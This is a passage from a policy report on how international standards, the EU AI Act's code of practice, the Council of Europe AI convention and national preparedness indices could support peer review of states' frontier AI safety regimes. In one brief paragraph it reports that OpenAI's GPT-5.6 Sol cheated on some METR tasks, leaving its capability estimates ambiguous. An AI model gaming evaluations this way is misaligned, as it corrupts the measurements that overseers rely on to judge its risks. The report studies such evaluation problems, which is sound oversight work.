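| The result follows | No model's risks exceed the national thresholds | No model's risks exceed its developer's approved thresholds |

In a hypothetical case, developers in two countries measure how much their models raise novices' success rate on a harmless stand-in for a dangerous laboratory task. The first developer treats a rise of 10 percentage points as intolerable, while the second allows up to 30. Both models produce a rise of 20 points. The first developer has to add safeguards or stop, but the second can release its model as it is. Both developers keep their Seoul commitments.

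If the second country's authority had approved the 30-point threshold, reviewers could ask for its reasons. They might find a careful analysis, or find that the authority had simply accepted the company's figure. If each government had set its own threshold, reviewers could compare the two directly and test every developer in a country against the same threshold.

However, neither version makes 30 points a failure. A government could itself set a lax threshold, perhaps just high enough for its most successful developer to pass. The reference standard would therefore need a minimum of its own. If it barred states from tolerating a rise of more than 15 points, the second country would fall short whichever version it had chosen.

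If an authority had approved Anthropic's old policy, the company would have needed the authority's consent to drop the pledge, and reviewers could later have examined the authority's decision. If the government had instead set the thresholds, Anthropic could have rewritten its policy without changing the legal limit.

National thresholds are easier to compare, but they require more of the government, which needs experts who can choose a sensible level and revise it as models and tests change. An approving authority can draw on what developers already know, but it depends on them for much of its evidence and may end up with a different threshold for each company. Anthropic itself wrote that third parties should probably decide whether a developer's safety arguments are adequate, and that countries should harmonise their standards of evidence. This position is closer to approval than to thresholds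 set in law.

Both versions also need a rule for inconclusive tests. Anthropic's laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. In doubtful cases, the company applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. A standard could likewise require the authority to treat a model as having crossed a threshold if it cannot tell whether the model has. Reviewers could then pick a few doubtful cases from the authority's files and check whether it did so.

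Approval is probably the easier version to adopt first. California already requires developers to write down their thresholds, and would need to add an authority that can reject them. Governments could begin the common minimum with the use of AI to help make chemical or biological weapons, a risk that 27 of them and the EU named at Seoul.

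## Technical standards and the EU code of practice

A national limit on how much an AI model may help someone make a biological weapon works only if a test can reliably show whether a model has exceeded it. Governments seldom write such tests and usually rely on technical standards, which specialised bodies draft by consensus. The main international bodies are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publish AI standards jointly. In Europe, CEN and CENELEC do similar work, partly at the request of the European Commission.

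### What each kind of standard can prove

"Meeting a standard" can mean different things. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) mentions all the examples in the table below but groups them differently.

| Kind of standard | Example | What meeting it shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management system | ISO/IEC 42001, on how an organisation manages its AI work | The organisation has a process and follows it | Whether its models are safe |
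| Product or system requirement | IEEE 7001, which sets testable levels of transparency for autonomous systems | The product had a certain property when someone assessed it | Whether that property is enough to prevent harm |
| Measurement method | ISO/IEC 24029-2, on assessing the robustness of neural networks | Someone obtained a result in a repeatable way | Which result is good enough |

A country that wanted to control the risk of biological misuse would need a measurement method to show how much a model helps novices, a product requirement to set the most help a model may give, and a management system to make sure the developer tests every new model this way. For severe risks, management systems are the most advanced and product requirements barely exist.

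### ISO/IEC 42001 and its certificates

ISO/IEC 42001 (*Information technology*, 2023) was the first management-system standard for AI. It is 51 pages long and applies to organisations of any size that provide or use AI.

The requirements are in seven clauses, ordered as in ISO's standards for quality and information security. The organisation decides what its management system will cover (clause 4). Top management adopts an AI policy and assigns responsibilities (clause 5). The organisation then assesses its AI risks, chooses how to treat them, assesses the impact of its systems and sets objectives (clause 6). It provides the staff, skills and documents (clause 7), carries out its plans (clause 8), monitors and audits itself (clause 9), and corrects what has gone wrong (clause 10). Annexes list controls it can use and explain how to apply them.

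ISO/IEC leaves most of the content of its standard to the organisation that adopts it. It deliberately avoids "specific guidance on management processes" and lets each organisation set its own AI objectives. It defines effectiveness as the extent to which an organisation carries out its planned activities and achieves its planned results, so a company with modest plans can be fully effective. FATF assessors, by contrast, use "effectiveness" to mean achieving outcomes that the FATF chose.

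Independent certification bodies, not ISO or IEC, issue certificates after an audit. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025), sets rules for these bodies on how long audits should take, later surveillance and recertification, and the suspension or withdrawal of certificates. Ireland's standards authority, NSAI, says it adjusts audit time for factors such as complex systems and high-risk uses. Auditors may therefore spend longer at a frontier developer than at a small software firm, but they still audit the developer's management system.

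Suppose a developer finds that its new model gives substantial help with a dangerous pathogen. The developer records the finding, compares it with its own risk criteria, accepts the risk and has a senior manager sign the decision. An auditor would check that these steps took place and followed the developer's procedures. Neither the auditor nor the standard limits how much help the model may give. The certificate therefore doesn't show what dangerous capabilities the model has, how well its safeguards resist misuse or whether outsiders have tested it. The certificate may not cover the whole company, because the company decides its scope.

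A certificate still has some value for a reviewer. A company with a working management system should be able to produce its risk assessments and audit results when a national authority asks for them, and the reviewer can ask whether the authority has ever requested them.

The European Commission considered whether ISO/IEC 42001 could satisfy Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a quality management system. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, it said it had found the standard unsuitable because of "foundational differences" over what risk means and what the management system is for. ISO/IEC defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", which can be good or bad for the organisation. The AI Act defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A company could therefore manage risk well by the ISO/IEC definition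 and still expose the public to considerable risk of harm.

### From a standard to a legal presumption

Since 1985, the EU has often limited its product laws to essential requirements and left the technical details to harmonised standards. The Commission requests a standard, CEN and CENELEC draft it, and the Commission checks the result. If satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

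A provider that follows the standard then benefits from a presumption of conformity, which means authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A provider can use another method, but it must then show that the method satisfies the law.

The Commission's checklist for these standards would also help anyone drafting a reference standard. Under it, wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and tests should be reproducible and allow objective verification. Requirements should concern a product's design and properties, and should not depend on its maker's competence or resources. About a dozen officials applied the checklist to all the AI drafts in February 2025 and found problems with the drafts' level of technical detail, their scope and how they fitted together.

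### One standard in force and later deadlines

CEN and CENELEC have fallen well behind schedule. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission made its first request in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025. The Commission later extended the deadline to August 2025, which the two bodies also missed.

The first harmonised standard for the AI Act gained legal effect in October 2026. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a law firm's update, identifies it as EN 18286:2026, a quality management standard and thus another one about how a company organises its work. Following it gives a provider a presumption of conformity with Article 17 only. The provider must still show that its system meets the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight.

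According to Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, the committee has published 18 documents and has 35 in development. But the published ones include technical reports and a standard on the competence of AI ethicists, which give no presumption of conformity. The draft on risk management, CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went out for comment only in May 2026.

The missing standards were one reason why EU lawmakers postponed the rules themselves. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 regulation that amends the AI Act, moved two dates:

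- Rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment, education and border management, will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026.
- Rules for high-risk AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

Most of this work has little to do with the severe risks from frontier models. A standard for recruitment software may protect job applicants from discrimination, but a reviewer can't use it to judge whether a country can stop the release of a model that helps to make weapons. The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, but by October 2026 the Commission had not asked for any standards to support those rules and was directing developers to a code of practice instead.

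### The Safety and Security chapter

The Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025, after independent experts had drafted it with comments from companies, governments and civil society. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last of these is for providers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the large-scale risks that the most capable models pose. The chapter contains ten commitments:

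- **Framework.** Providers write a safety framework, keep it up to date and give it to the AI Office (commitment 1).
- **Risk assessment.** They identify systemic risks, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable before going ahead (2 to 4).
- **Protection.** They build safeguards into their models and protect them from theft (5 and 6).
- **Reporting.** They give the AI Office a report on each model (7) and tell it about serious incidents (9).
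- **Organisation.** They assign responsibility for systemic risks (8), keep records and publish summaries where necessary (10).

Every provider that signs the chapter must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The requirement to consider loss of control goes further than the Seoul commitments, under which Cohere could leave autonomous and self-replicating models out of its framework.

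The EU code sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. A provider must send its first report within two days of learning that its model may have been involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model, ten days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm to people's health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The Hiroshima code asks developers only to work towards responsible reporting, without a deadline or a named recipient.

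The chapter is much less specific about how much risk is too much. Providers define their own risk tiers and criteria for acceptable risk. The Seoul commitments and California's law have the same weakness, although here an authority receives the criteria and can question them.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and no leading Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

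Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act applies to every provider of such a model on the EU market, including Meta. A signatory can point to the code as evidence that it complies with the Act, while other providers have to show that their own methods are adequate. But the code does not give a presumption of conformity, because only a harmonised standard can do so under the Act. Even a company that follows the code closely therefore has less legal protection than a recruitment-software firm will have if it follows EN 18286.

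The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). A reviewer could ask for the file on each case and check what the companies had reported, when, and what the Commission did next.

### Who is responsible for risk, in two texts

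Both ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU code require a company to decide who is responsible for what. Under clause 5.3 of ISO/IEC 42001, top management must assign the relevant roles and make them known within the organisation. It must name someone to ensure that the management system meets the standard, and someone to report on its performance. Neither role has to include responsibility for the danger that a model poses.

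Commitment 8 of the EU code divides responsibility for systemic risk into four parts: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses this division in detail. In a typical company, a board committee might oversee the risk, the executive in charge of developing models might own it, a chief risk officer might monitor it, and auditors might check the others' work. The provider must describe the division in its safety framework and give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power to do their jobs.

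Two review teams could fairly easily agree on whether a developer had assigned all four responsibilities by reading the safety framework, asking who held each post and looking at the budget. Under clause 5.3, the same teams could confirm that someone was in charge of the management system yet learn almost nothing about who could stop a dangerous release.

Even so, Commitment 8 was unclear enough that the Commission published a report on how to interpret it. The report concentrates on the four responsibilities because they most needed clarification, and it provides a detailed checklist for them. Another part of the commitment requires providers to promote a "healthy risk culture", and two review teams could disagree indefinitely about whether a provider had done so. The EU code is more precise than ISO/IEC 42001, but reviewers would still need something like the FATF's Methodology to apply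 it.

### Measuring what models can do

In February 2026, the International Network published points of consensus on how to run automated evaluations, in which software gives a model a set of tasks and scores its answers. This matters for peer review because a state can hardly dispute a foreign team's test results if its own institute agreed to the method. But states could still disagree about which score is too dangerous.

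The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in the same month. NIST wants industry to lead in developing standards for AI agents, supports open protocols that let agents work together, and researches agents' security and identity. A government could use the resulting standards to require, for example, that an agent always identify itself to the systems it enters. The initiative's main aim is secure and widespread adoption of agents, and it sets no limits on severe risks.

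China has two main frameworks. A national standards committee published version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025, under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. It covers many risks, including misuse for weapons and loss of control. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. It is closer to a Western company's safety framework, with "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that a model must not cross. Both frameworks are voluntary, but they give Chinese officials a domestic source for ideas that might otherwise look like Western imports.

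Experts in different countries also agree to some extent on what to do next. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) comes from the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in China, and its contributors include Alibaba Cloud, Tencent, SaferAI and the British Standards Institution. One of the report's two leaders, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, also chairs the scientific panel that supports enforcement of the EU's AI Act. The report recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, against thresholds set in advance, and calls for countries to coordinate their evaluations so that the evidence is comparable and open to review. The writers speak for themselves and not for any government.

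A recent METR estimate shows how far such measurements are from supporting a legal threshold. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled human would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026, it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks. The estimated time horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the cheating, and METR did not consider the figures robust.

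If a reference standard required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would fall well below the threshold under one scoring method and far above it under the other two. Two review teams could then reach opposite findings from the same test runs about whether the national authority should have acted.

A standard could set the scoring rule so that the teams agree, but they might agree on a misleading number. Counting every instance of cheating as a failure makes the score too low for a model that could have done the work honestly, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Time horizons also measure general ability, and tests for a specific danger, such as help with a pathogen, may have different problems. Until the measures improve, reviewers could treat conflicting estimates like any other inconclusive test and check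 that the authority erred on the side of caution.

### The standards and the code on the six tests

The table applies the six tests to the three texts that have the most formal standing.

| Test | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 | EU code, Safety and Security chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addressee | Any organisation that provides or uses AI | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models |
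| Checkability | Good on whether a process exists, poor on whether it is enough | Probably better, since its drafters wrote it for a specific legal article | Good on documents and deadlines, poor on acceptable risk |
| Coverage | All kinds of AI, but no minimum list of severe risks | Quality management only | Four severe risks, but not the authority's own staff and powers |
| Results | Whatever the organisation planned | Mainly good processes | Risks that the provider considers acceptable |
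| Acceptance | Wide, through national standards bodies | The EU | The EU and most leading Western developers |
| Upkeep | ISO and IEC | CEN and CENELEC, with the Commission able to withdraw the legal effect | The AI Office |

All three fail the addressee test. ISO/IEC 42001 comes close to passing because ISO/IEC counts a public authority as an organisation, so a national AI regulator could be certified. But the certificate would cover the regulator's own use of AI, not its supervision of developers.

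ISO/IEC 42001 looks strongest on acceptance, because the national standards bodies of both the United States and China belong to ISO. However, those bodies vote on technical texts, and the American one is a private organisation, so their votes do not commit governments to a review.

The Safety and Security chapter does best overall, largely because the AI Act already requires developers to manage systemic risks and gives the AI Office power to check that they do. Within the EU, the first two steps of conversion are therefore complete. A drafter could take the incident deadlines almost unchanged and write that the state should require developers to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, and should follow up every report. However, governments outside the EU had no part in choosing that deadline, and some would object to importing a European rule under another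 name.

### Standards as a lower layer

Since none of these texts can serve as the reference standard, it may be better to put them underneath one. Agarwal and Nene propose such a structure for AI governance in general, with laws at the top, followed by standards, assessment procedures, assessment tools and certification. Each layer is narrower and more detailed than the one above. The IAEA similarly puts its Safety Guides under requirements that governments and regulators must meet.

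For AI, a standard in the upper layer might be that the state should ensure that independent experts test, before release, whether each frontier model could help someone with biological weapons. The lower layer would list accepted ways to run the test. A country could use a different method if it showed that the method was at least as reliable. Experts could update the methods every year without reopening the agreement between governments, and a country with a small testing institute could adopt a method that others had already tried.

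This division works well for test methods but badly for risk thresholds. The Commission describes standardisation as private, "market driven and consensus-based". That process is reasonable for deciding how to run a test, but how much risk the public should bear is a political question. If governments left that question to the lower layer, companies would again help to set their own limits, as under the Seoul commitments but less visibly. Acceptable risk therefore belongs in the upper layer, even though it is the hardest thing for governments to agree on.

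Providers could have complied with the EU AI Act without harmonised standards, which are optional. Lawmakers nevertheless postponed the rules on high-risk uses by 16 months, partly because the standards were missing. To prevent similar delays, an AI reference standard should specify that a state's duties apply even if the technical documents are unfinished.

Ownership would be more complicated than at the IAEA, which publishes both its requirements and its guides. If governments cited an ISO standard, ISO could revise it in a way they disliked. ISO/IEC 42001 has a simple solution for its own references to other standards, which is that only the cited edition applies when a reference has a date. Governments could also cite dated editions and decide whether to adopt each new one.

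### Slow drafting, industry influence and paywalls

Critics of the European standards process make three complaints, and all of them would matter if governments put technical standards under a reference standard.

The delay is undisputed, and CEN and CENELEC (2025) tried to shorten it by allowing a draft that receives enough support in the public enquiry to skip the formal vote that normally follows. The committee would deal with any comments in the next version. The two organisations also set up a smaller group to finish the most delayed drafts. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned that these steps could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. CEN and CENELEC replied that the measure was exceptional and temporary, and that the enquiry remained open to everyone. EN 18286 gained legal effect about a year after its enquiry was due to begin, which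 is quick for a standard but slow compared with the release of new models. Delays would do less harm if technical standards formed a lower layer that states did not have to wait for.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the work on AI standards. It asked for public minutes, the names of experts' employers and a list of consultants' clients. The Commission answered that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee, according to a survey by one of the committee's own groups. It also argued that the work needs industry's technical knowledge, and that AI providers could not take part if standards bodies had to follow the conflict-of-interest rules for the Commission's expert groups.

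The survey is rather weak evidence. The Commission has no official statistics, and the committee's member list omits employers. An "independent" expert may be a consultant with clients in the industry, so the campaign group wants the client lists. The committee's code of conduct forbids participants to reveal other attendees' names or employers without permission.

Other interests have some influence. An association of small businesses leads the working group drafting the standards on risk management and quality management, and trade unions and consumer groups take part in the committee's work. The EU helps pay for this. Its annual grants for all standards work, including AI, average €1.37 million for the consumer organisation and €366,000 for the trade unions, amounts that a large AI developer could easily match.

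CEN and CENELEC say they have done more than usual to inform the public about AI standards, with a committee website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter on inclusiveness. The European Ombudsman was not fully satisfied. Her letter of April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, pointed out that courts had yet to decide whether the public interest requires access to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. In November, her *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced that she had asked the Commission for improvements. Governments that rely on technical standards in peer reviews could choose to cite only those whose drafters have disclosed their employers and clients.

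The third complaint concerns access to the finished texts. ISO, IEC and the European bodies sell most of their standards, including ISO/IEC 42001. In March 2024, the EU's highest court found an "overriding public interest" in disclosing harmonised standards, as Euronews (2024) reported. The Commission accepts this, but only for standards whose references it has published in the Official Journal, because only these have legal effect. It says disclosing drafts and working papers would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The ruling therefore helps people read EN 18286, but it does not help them read ISO/IEC 42001 or see how a committee reached its decision.

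If peer reviewers found that a country had failed to follow a standard that its journalists and members of parliament had to buy, few people there could judge whether the finding was fair. An IAEA mission prints the passage behind each recommendation, and anyone can read the rest of the standard for free. Governments could avoid the paywall problem by citing only standards that are free to read, or by paying standards bodies to make the ones they need free.

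## Texts and indices that already address states

A few texts need no conversion because they already set out what governments should do. The main ones are a Council of Europe treaty, the OECD AI Principles and a UNESCO recommendation on ethics. This is an advantage over the Hiroshima code and the Seoul commitments, but a small one if the texts don't cover the dangers that a review of AI safety regimes is supposed to examine.

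### A treaty on AI and human rights

The Council of Europe (2024), a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The EU and 11 non-member states, including the United States, Japan and Israel, joined the negotiations, but China did not.

Most of the duties begin with the words "each Party shall adopt or maintain measures". Parties must keep AI activities consistent with their human-rights obligations (Article 4), protect courts and democratic institutions (Article 5), set adequate transparency and oversight requirements (Article 8) and ensure accountability for harm (Article 9).

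Two later articles come closer to describing a national AI safety regime. Under Article 16, parties must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Where appropriate, these include testing a system before its first use. Under Article 26, parties must have an oversight mechanism that works independently and has the powers, expertise and resources it needs. The IAEA requires much the same of nuclear regulators, but the Hiroshima code and the Seoul commitments have no comparable requirement.

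The difficulty is that a party can comply by doing very little. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report (2024), which shows what the drafters intended but is not an authoritative interpretation, parties can rely on existing laws, non-binding measures, guidance and industry agreements that support self-regulation. A government that only circulates advice could therefore claim to have taken measures, just as one that passes a statute with heavy fines could. FATF assessors would give no credit for the advice when rating technical compliance.

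Each party also starts from its own assessment of the risks and decides how to balance competing interests. The FATF lets its assessors reject a country's view of its risks, but a reviewer using the convention would find it hard to tell a government that it had underestimated the dangers of AI.

The convention also doesn't set a single standard for private companies, which build most frontier models. A party must apply the convention to its public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, it must declare whether it will apply the same principles or take "other appropriate measures". The first declarations differ, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Norway will apply the principles to private actors, and the EU will do so through the AI Act. Ukraine chose other appropriate measures and did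 not specify them. Reviewers would therefore have to judge Norway and Ukraine by different standards, and either country could amend its declaration at any time.

### What the treaty leaves out

The convention does not cover national defence. Parties also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, but those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions.

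The second exclusion could cover much more than armies and intelligence services. Governments tend to treat tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks as security matters, even when the model is a commercial product. A party could argue that such tests are exempt, even though they are the ones a reviewer of severe risks would most want to see.

The convention also exempts research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Some severe risks arise at that stage, including theft of an unreleased model and loss of control during testing. Reviewers could argue that the treaty covers dangerous testing, but they would have to do so case by case.

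A lawyer might still argue that the treaty covers severe risks through human rights, since states have a duty to protect life and a model that helped someone start an epidemic would threaten many lives. The argument is sound but limited. Article 16 would then require the state to assess and reduce the risk, but reviewers would still have no list of dangerous capabilities and no threshold at which a state must stop a release. The drafters had other harms in mind. The explanatory report's examples include welfare benefits, credit, recruitment, policing and border control, and the report confines the treaty to matters within the Council of Europe's mandate.

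### Many signatures, one ratification

Albania became the 21st signatory in June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The signatories include the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and the EU, but not China or South Korea. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026, and the Dutch Treaty Database showed no other ratification as of 23 October.

According to a summary on LexBlog, the convention can enter into force no sooner than three months after it has five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members. The EU is not a Council member, so three Council members still have to ratify. With one ratification in late October, the convention cannot enter into force before February 2027.

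Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article based on the work of the lawyer Mujib Jimoh, offers two explanations for the delay. One is that ratification requires parliamentary votes, legal checks and sometimes new laws. The other is that governments may be wary of the Conference of the Parties, the body that would follow up on the treaty once it was in force.

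The Conference would interpret the convention, monitor how parties carried it out and, over time, develop shared expectations. It would not be a court and could not impose sanctions. Each party would report to it within two years of joining and periodically after that, in a format the Conference would choose. Nobody would have to examine one state's report on behalf of the others, so this is not yet peer review. The parties could add a review later, as the parties to the UN Convention against Corruption did six years after that treaty opened for signature.

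If Portfolio's second explanation is right, the prospect of something like peer review is slowing the treaty down. The evidence for this is thin, since slow parliaments alone could explain a two-year delay. In the meantime, signatories are legally obliged not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Jimoh calls the result "expressive hard law", a binding form that governments use, for now, mainly to show what they support.

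China could ask to join. Any state is eligible, but LexBlog reports that admission requires unanimous approval, so a single objection would keep it out.

### The OECD AI Principles

The OECD adopted its Recommendation on AI, usually called the OECD AI Principles, in May 2019 and revised it in 2024. The text has two halves. One sets out principles for the organisations and people who develop or operate AI. The other makes five recommendations to governments:

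- invest in AI research and development;
- build up the data, computing power and other infrastructure that AI depends on;
- create a policy environment that helps trustworthy AI move from research into use, and adapt regulation accordingly;
- teach people the skills they need, and help workers through changes in the labour market;
- cooperate with other countries, including on technical standards.

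The five are mostly advice on how to benefit from AI, and a government could follow them all without ever testing a model for dangerous capabilities.

The OECD text's safety content is in its other half, in principles addressed to developers and operators. Under these principles, AI systems should not pose unreasonable safety or security risks and, since the revision, people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that threatens to cause undue harm. The provisions that promote AI therefore pass the addressee test, but a drafter would still have to rewrite the safety principles to address states.

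The OECD tracks government action through a public database of national AI policies, and it reports on how countries are carrying out the Recommendation. The database makes it easy to check whether a country has an AI strategy or a coordinating body, but an entry shows only that a policy exists. The OECD also published a common framework for reporting AI incidents in February 2025, and countries can adapt its items of information to their own systems. A reviewer would probably find this framework more useful than the Principles, although it concerns the form of a report and leaves each state to decide who must file one.

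The Principles' great strength is that they are widely accepted. Every OECD member and some other states support them, and in 2019 the G20, which includes China, endorsed principles drawn from them. The Council of Europe's drafters also took their definition of an AI system from the OECD. Governments accepted the Principles easily because the text demands so little, so their support doesn't indicate whether they would accept a stricter one.

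### UNESCO's readiness assessment

UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in November 2021, with the support of 193 member states. The Recommendation asks governments to act in areas including data, education, health, gender, culture and the environment. It says that humans should not hand life-and-death decisions to machines and that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. It does not address frontier models separately.

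UNESCO published its Readiness Assessment Methodology in 2023 to help governments apply the Recommendation. A country works with UNESCO and local experts to answer a long list of questions on five dimensions: law and regulation, society and culture, science and education, the economy, and technology and infrastructure. Some answers are statistics, such as research spending or the share of people with internet access, and others describe laws and institutions. The assessment ends with a national report that includes recommendations.

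Chile was among the first countries to complete UNESCO's assessment. Several dozen have since begun it, but fewer have finished, and UNESCO's headline totals tend to include countries that are still working on it.

The process resembles the self-assessment at the start of a peer review, and it shows that many governments will answer detailed questions about AI if the outcome is help rather than a grade. But they are the wrong questions for assessing severe risks. A country could learn that it has too few AI graduates and poor rural broadband, both of which matter, but not whether any official could obtain the safety tests for a model its citizens use every day.

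American participation is also in doubt. The United States was not a member when UNESCO adopted the Recommendation, rejoined in 2023 and is due to leave again at the end of December 2026.

### The World Internet Conference assesses 24 countries

The treaty and the two recommendations do not give reviewers precise criteria. The World Internet Conference offers many criteria, but states have no agreed duty to meet them. Besides its recommendations on testing, its November 2026 report assesses how well prepared 24 countries are for frontier AI risks.

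The World Internet Conference (2026) is headquartered in Beijing and calls itself an international organisation. Ó hÉigeartaigh, from Cambridge, leads the programme with Zeng Yi, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, according to China Daily (2025). Contributors came from several continents, but everyone in the writing group worked for the Conference or a Chinese research institution. A government that did badly would surely point this out, whatever the quality of the work.

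The sample includes the United States, China, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea, as well as Ethiopia, Egypt and Viet Nam. Thirteen of the countries are high-income, eight are upper-middle-income and three are poorer. Preparedness has six dimensions, which are divided into 22 secondary indicators and then into 130 yes-or-no questions. Each answer is recorded with its source document, the document's date and where it was found.

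Some of their rules settle questions that any AI review would face. Directly applicable EU regulations count for France, Germany and Italy. State and provincial laws, such as California's, can count if the writers note how far they apply. General cybersecurity and data-protection laws do not count unless they mention AI. Laws and institutions had to exist by 31 August 2026, and enforcement and other actions had to take place between January 2024 and that date.

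A country receives one of five tiers, S, A, B, C or D, on each secondary indicator. The assessor starts with the conditions for S, the highest tier, and works down until the country meets a tier's conditions. Each tier requires a particular combination of facts, so a country cannot make up for a missing law with many minor arrangements. S and A are meant to indicate "relatively stable arrangements".

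| Dimension | Assessments in tier S or A | Weakest indicator, with countries in S or A |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% | Resources and capacity to implement policy (7 of 24) |
| Risk monitoring, early warning and response | 44% | Registration, auditing and anomaly detection (6 of 24) |
| Coordination and capacity building | 41% | Cross-border warnings and joint exercises (7 of 24) |
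| Verification and compliance | 36% | Incident reporting and near misses (6 of 24) |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% | Risk mitigation and deployment controls (5 of 24) |
| Accountability and ecosystem governance | 27% | Data, supply chains and open models (5 of 24) |

The order is plausible and fits the FATF's finding on money laundering that countries set up institutions more readily than they make them work. But some of the tiers are much easier to reach than others. Two-thirds of the countries reached S or A for standard-setting. For an A, a country needs a national AI standard, which can be a copy of an international one, and active membership of the ISO/IEC committee on AI. It also needs one further element, such as having published a standard since 2024. An active committee member could therefore earn an A by reissuing ISO/IEC 42001, which sets no limit on what a model may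 do.

### Incident reporting, from evidence to a tier

Indicator 3.2 covers incident reporting and the sharing of near misses. The assessor looks for six facts:

1. The country has an official channel for reporting AI incidents.
2. Its laws or formal rules require somebody to report them.
3. Reporting extends to near misses or warning signs.
4. Institutions have formal arrangements for passing the information on or informing the public.
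5. Officials have published a record of receiving or handling a specific incident since 2024.
6. Officials have responded to an incident in the country that appears in a public database.

These facts lead to a tier as follows:

| Tier | What the country needs |
|---|---|
| S | Facts 1, 2, 4 and 5, and either 3 or 6 |
| A | Facts 1, 2 and 5 |
| B | Any one of facts 1, 2 and 4, or both 5 and 6 |
| C | Fact 5 or fact 6 |
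| D | None of the above |

Suppose a country has just passed a law that requires developers to report serious incidents, and its authority has opened a website for the reports. The country has facts 1 and 2, but if the authority has published nothing about an actual incident, it receives a B. It moves up to A once the authority publishes an account of one incident it has handled. To reach S, it would also need arrangements for sharing the information, and either coverage of near misses or an official response to an incident in a public database.

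Only six of the 24 countries reached S or A. The step from B to A is sensible because it separates a law that officials use from one they have merely adopted. Two teams with the same documents would probably agree on a country's tier, but they would be less likely to agree on whether its measures are "appropriate" under the Hiroshima code.

The tier is much less informative about results. One published case since January 2024 is enough for an A, even if the authority never heard about dozens of others. The list doesn't cover how quickly reports arrive or whether anyone acted in time to limit the harm. Tier B also mixes very different countries. The country with the new law gets a B, and so does one with no reporting channel or duty to report, if its officials have published how they handled one incident and responded to one in a public database.

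### Limits of the assessment as a reference standard

The assessment uses only public information and counts an arrangement as absent if the sources searched contain no evidence of it, while acknowledging that it may still exist. This penalises secrecy even when it is justified. A state that tests models for weapons-related capabilities and keeps the results confidential would look less prepared than one that publishes tests of something harmless. Unlike an FATF evaluation, the Conference's published method has no stage at which a government answers questions or corrects mistakes.

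No state agreed to the criteria or the assessment. The paper states that nobody should treat the sample as a "judgment or ranking" of any country's capacity, calculates no overall scores, and lists the countries alphabetically within income groups. That restraint makes the work more useful to a future drafter, because governments have less reason to resent criteria that have not yet embarrassed them.

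A second Chinese index, from the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026) at Fudan University in Shanghai, ranked the United States first and China second. It covers 40 economies and gives equal weight to capability, responsibility, inclusiveness and sustainability. China scored highest on inclusiveness. The index takes account of the supply of open-weight models, which anyone can download, and of digital infrastructure built for poorer countries. These may be good things, but no authority can recall an open-weight model after its release, so reviewers of safety regimes might mark a country down for releases that improve its score in this index.

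A less obvious weakness of the Conference's criteria is that companies' actions can raise a country's tier. For red teaming and system evaluation, a country can reach A if "domestic institutions" have published results of both kinds, and the sources include companies' own reports on their models. A state could therefore receive an A because a developer there published its results, even if the government had done nothing. The criteria were meant to assess whole countries, so this is not an error, but reviewers who had to make recommendations to a government would need to separate its actions from those of companies.

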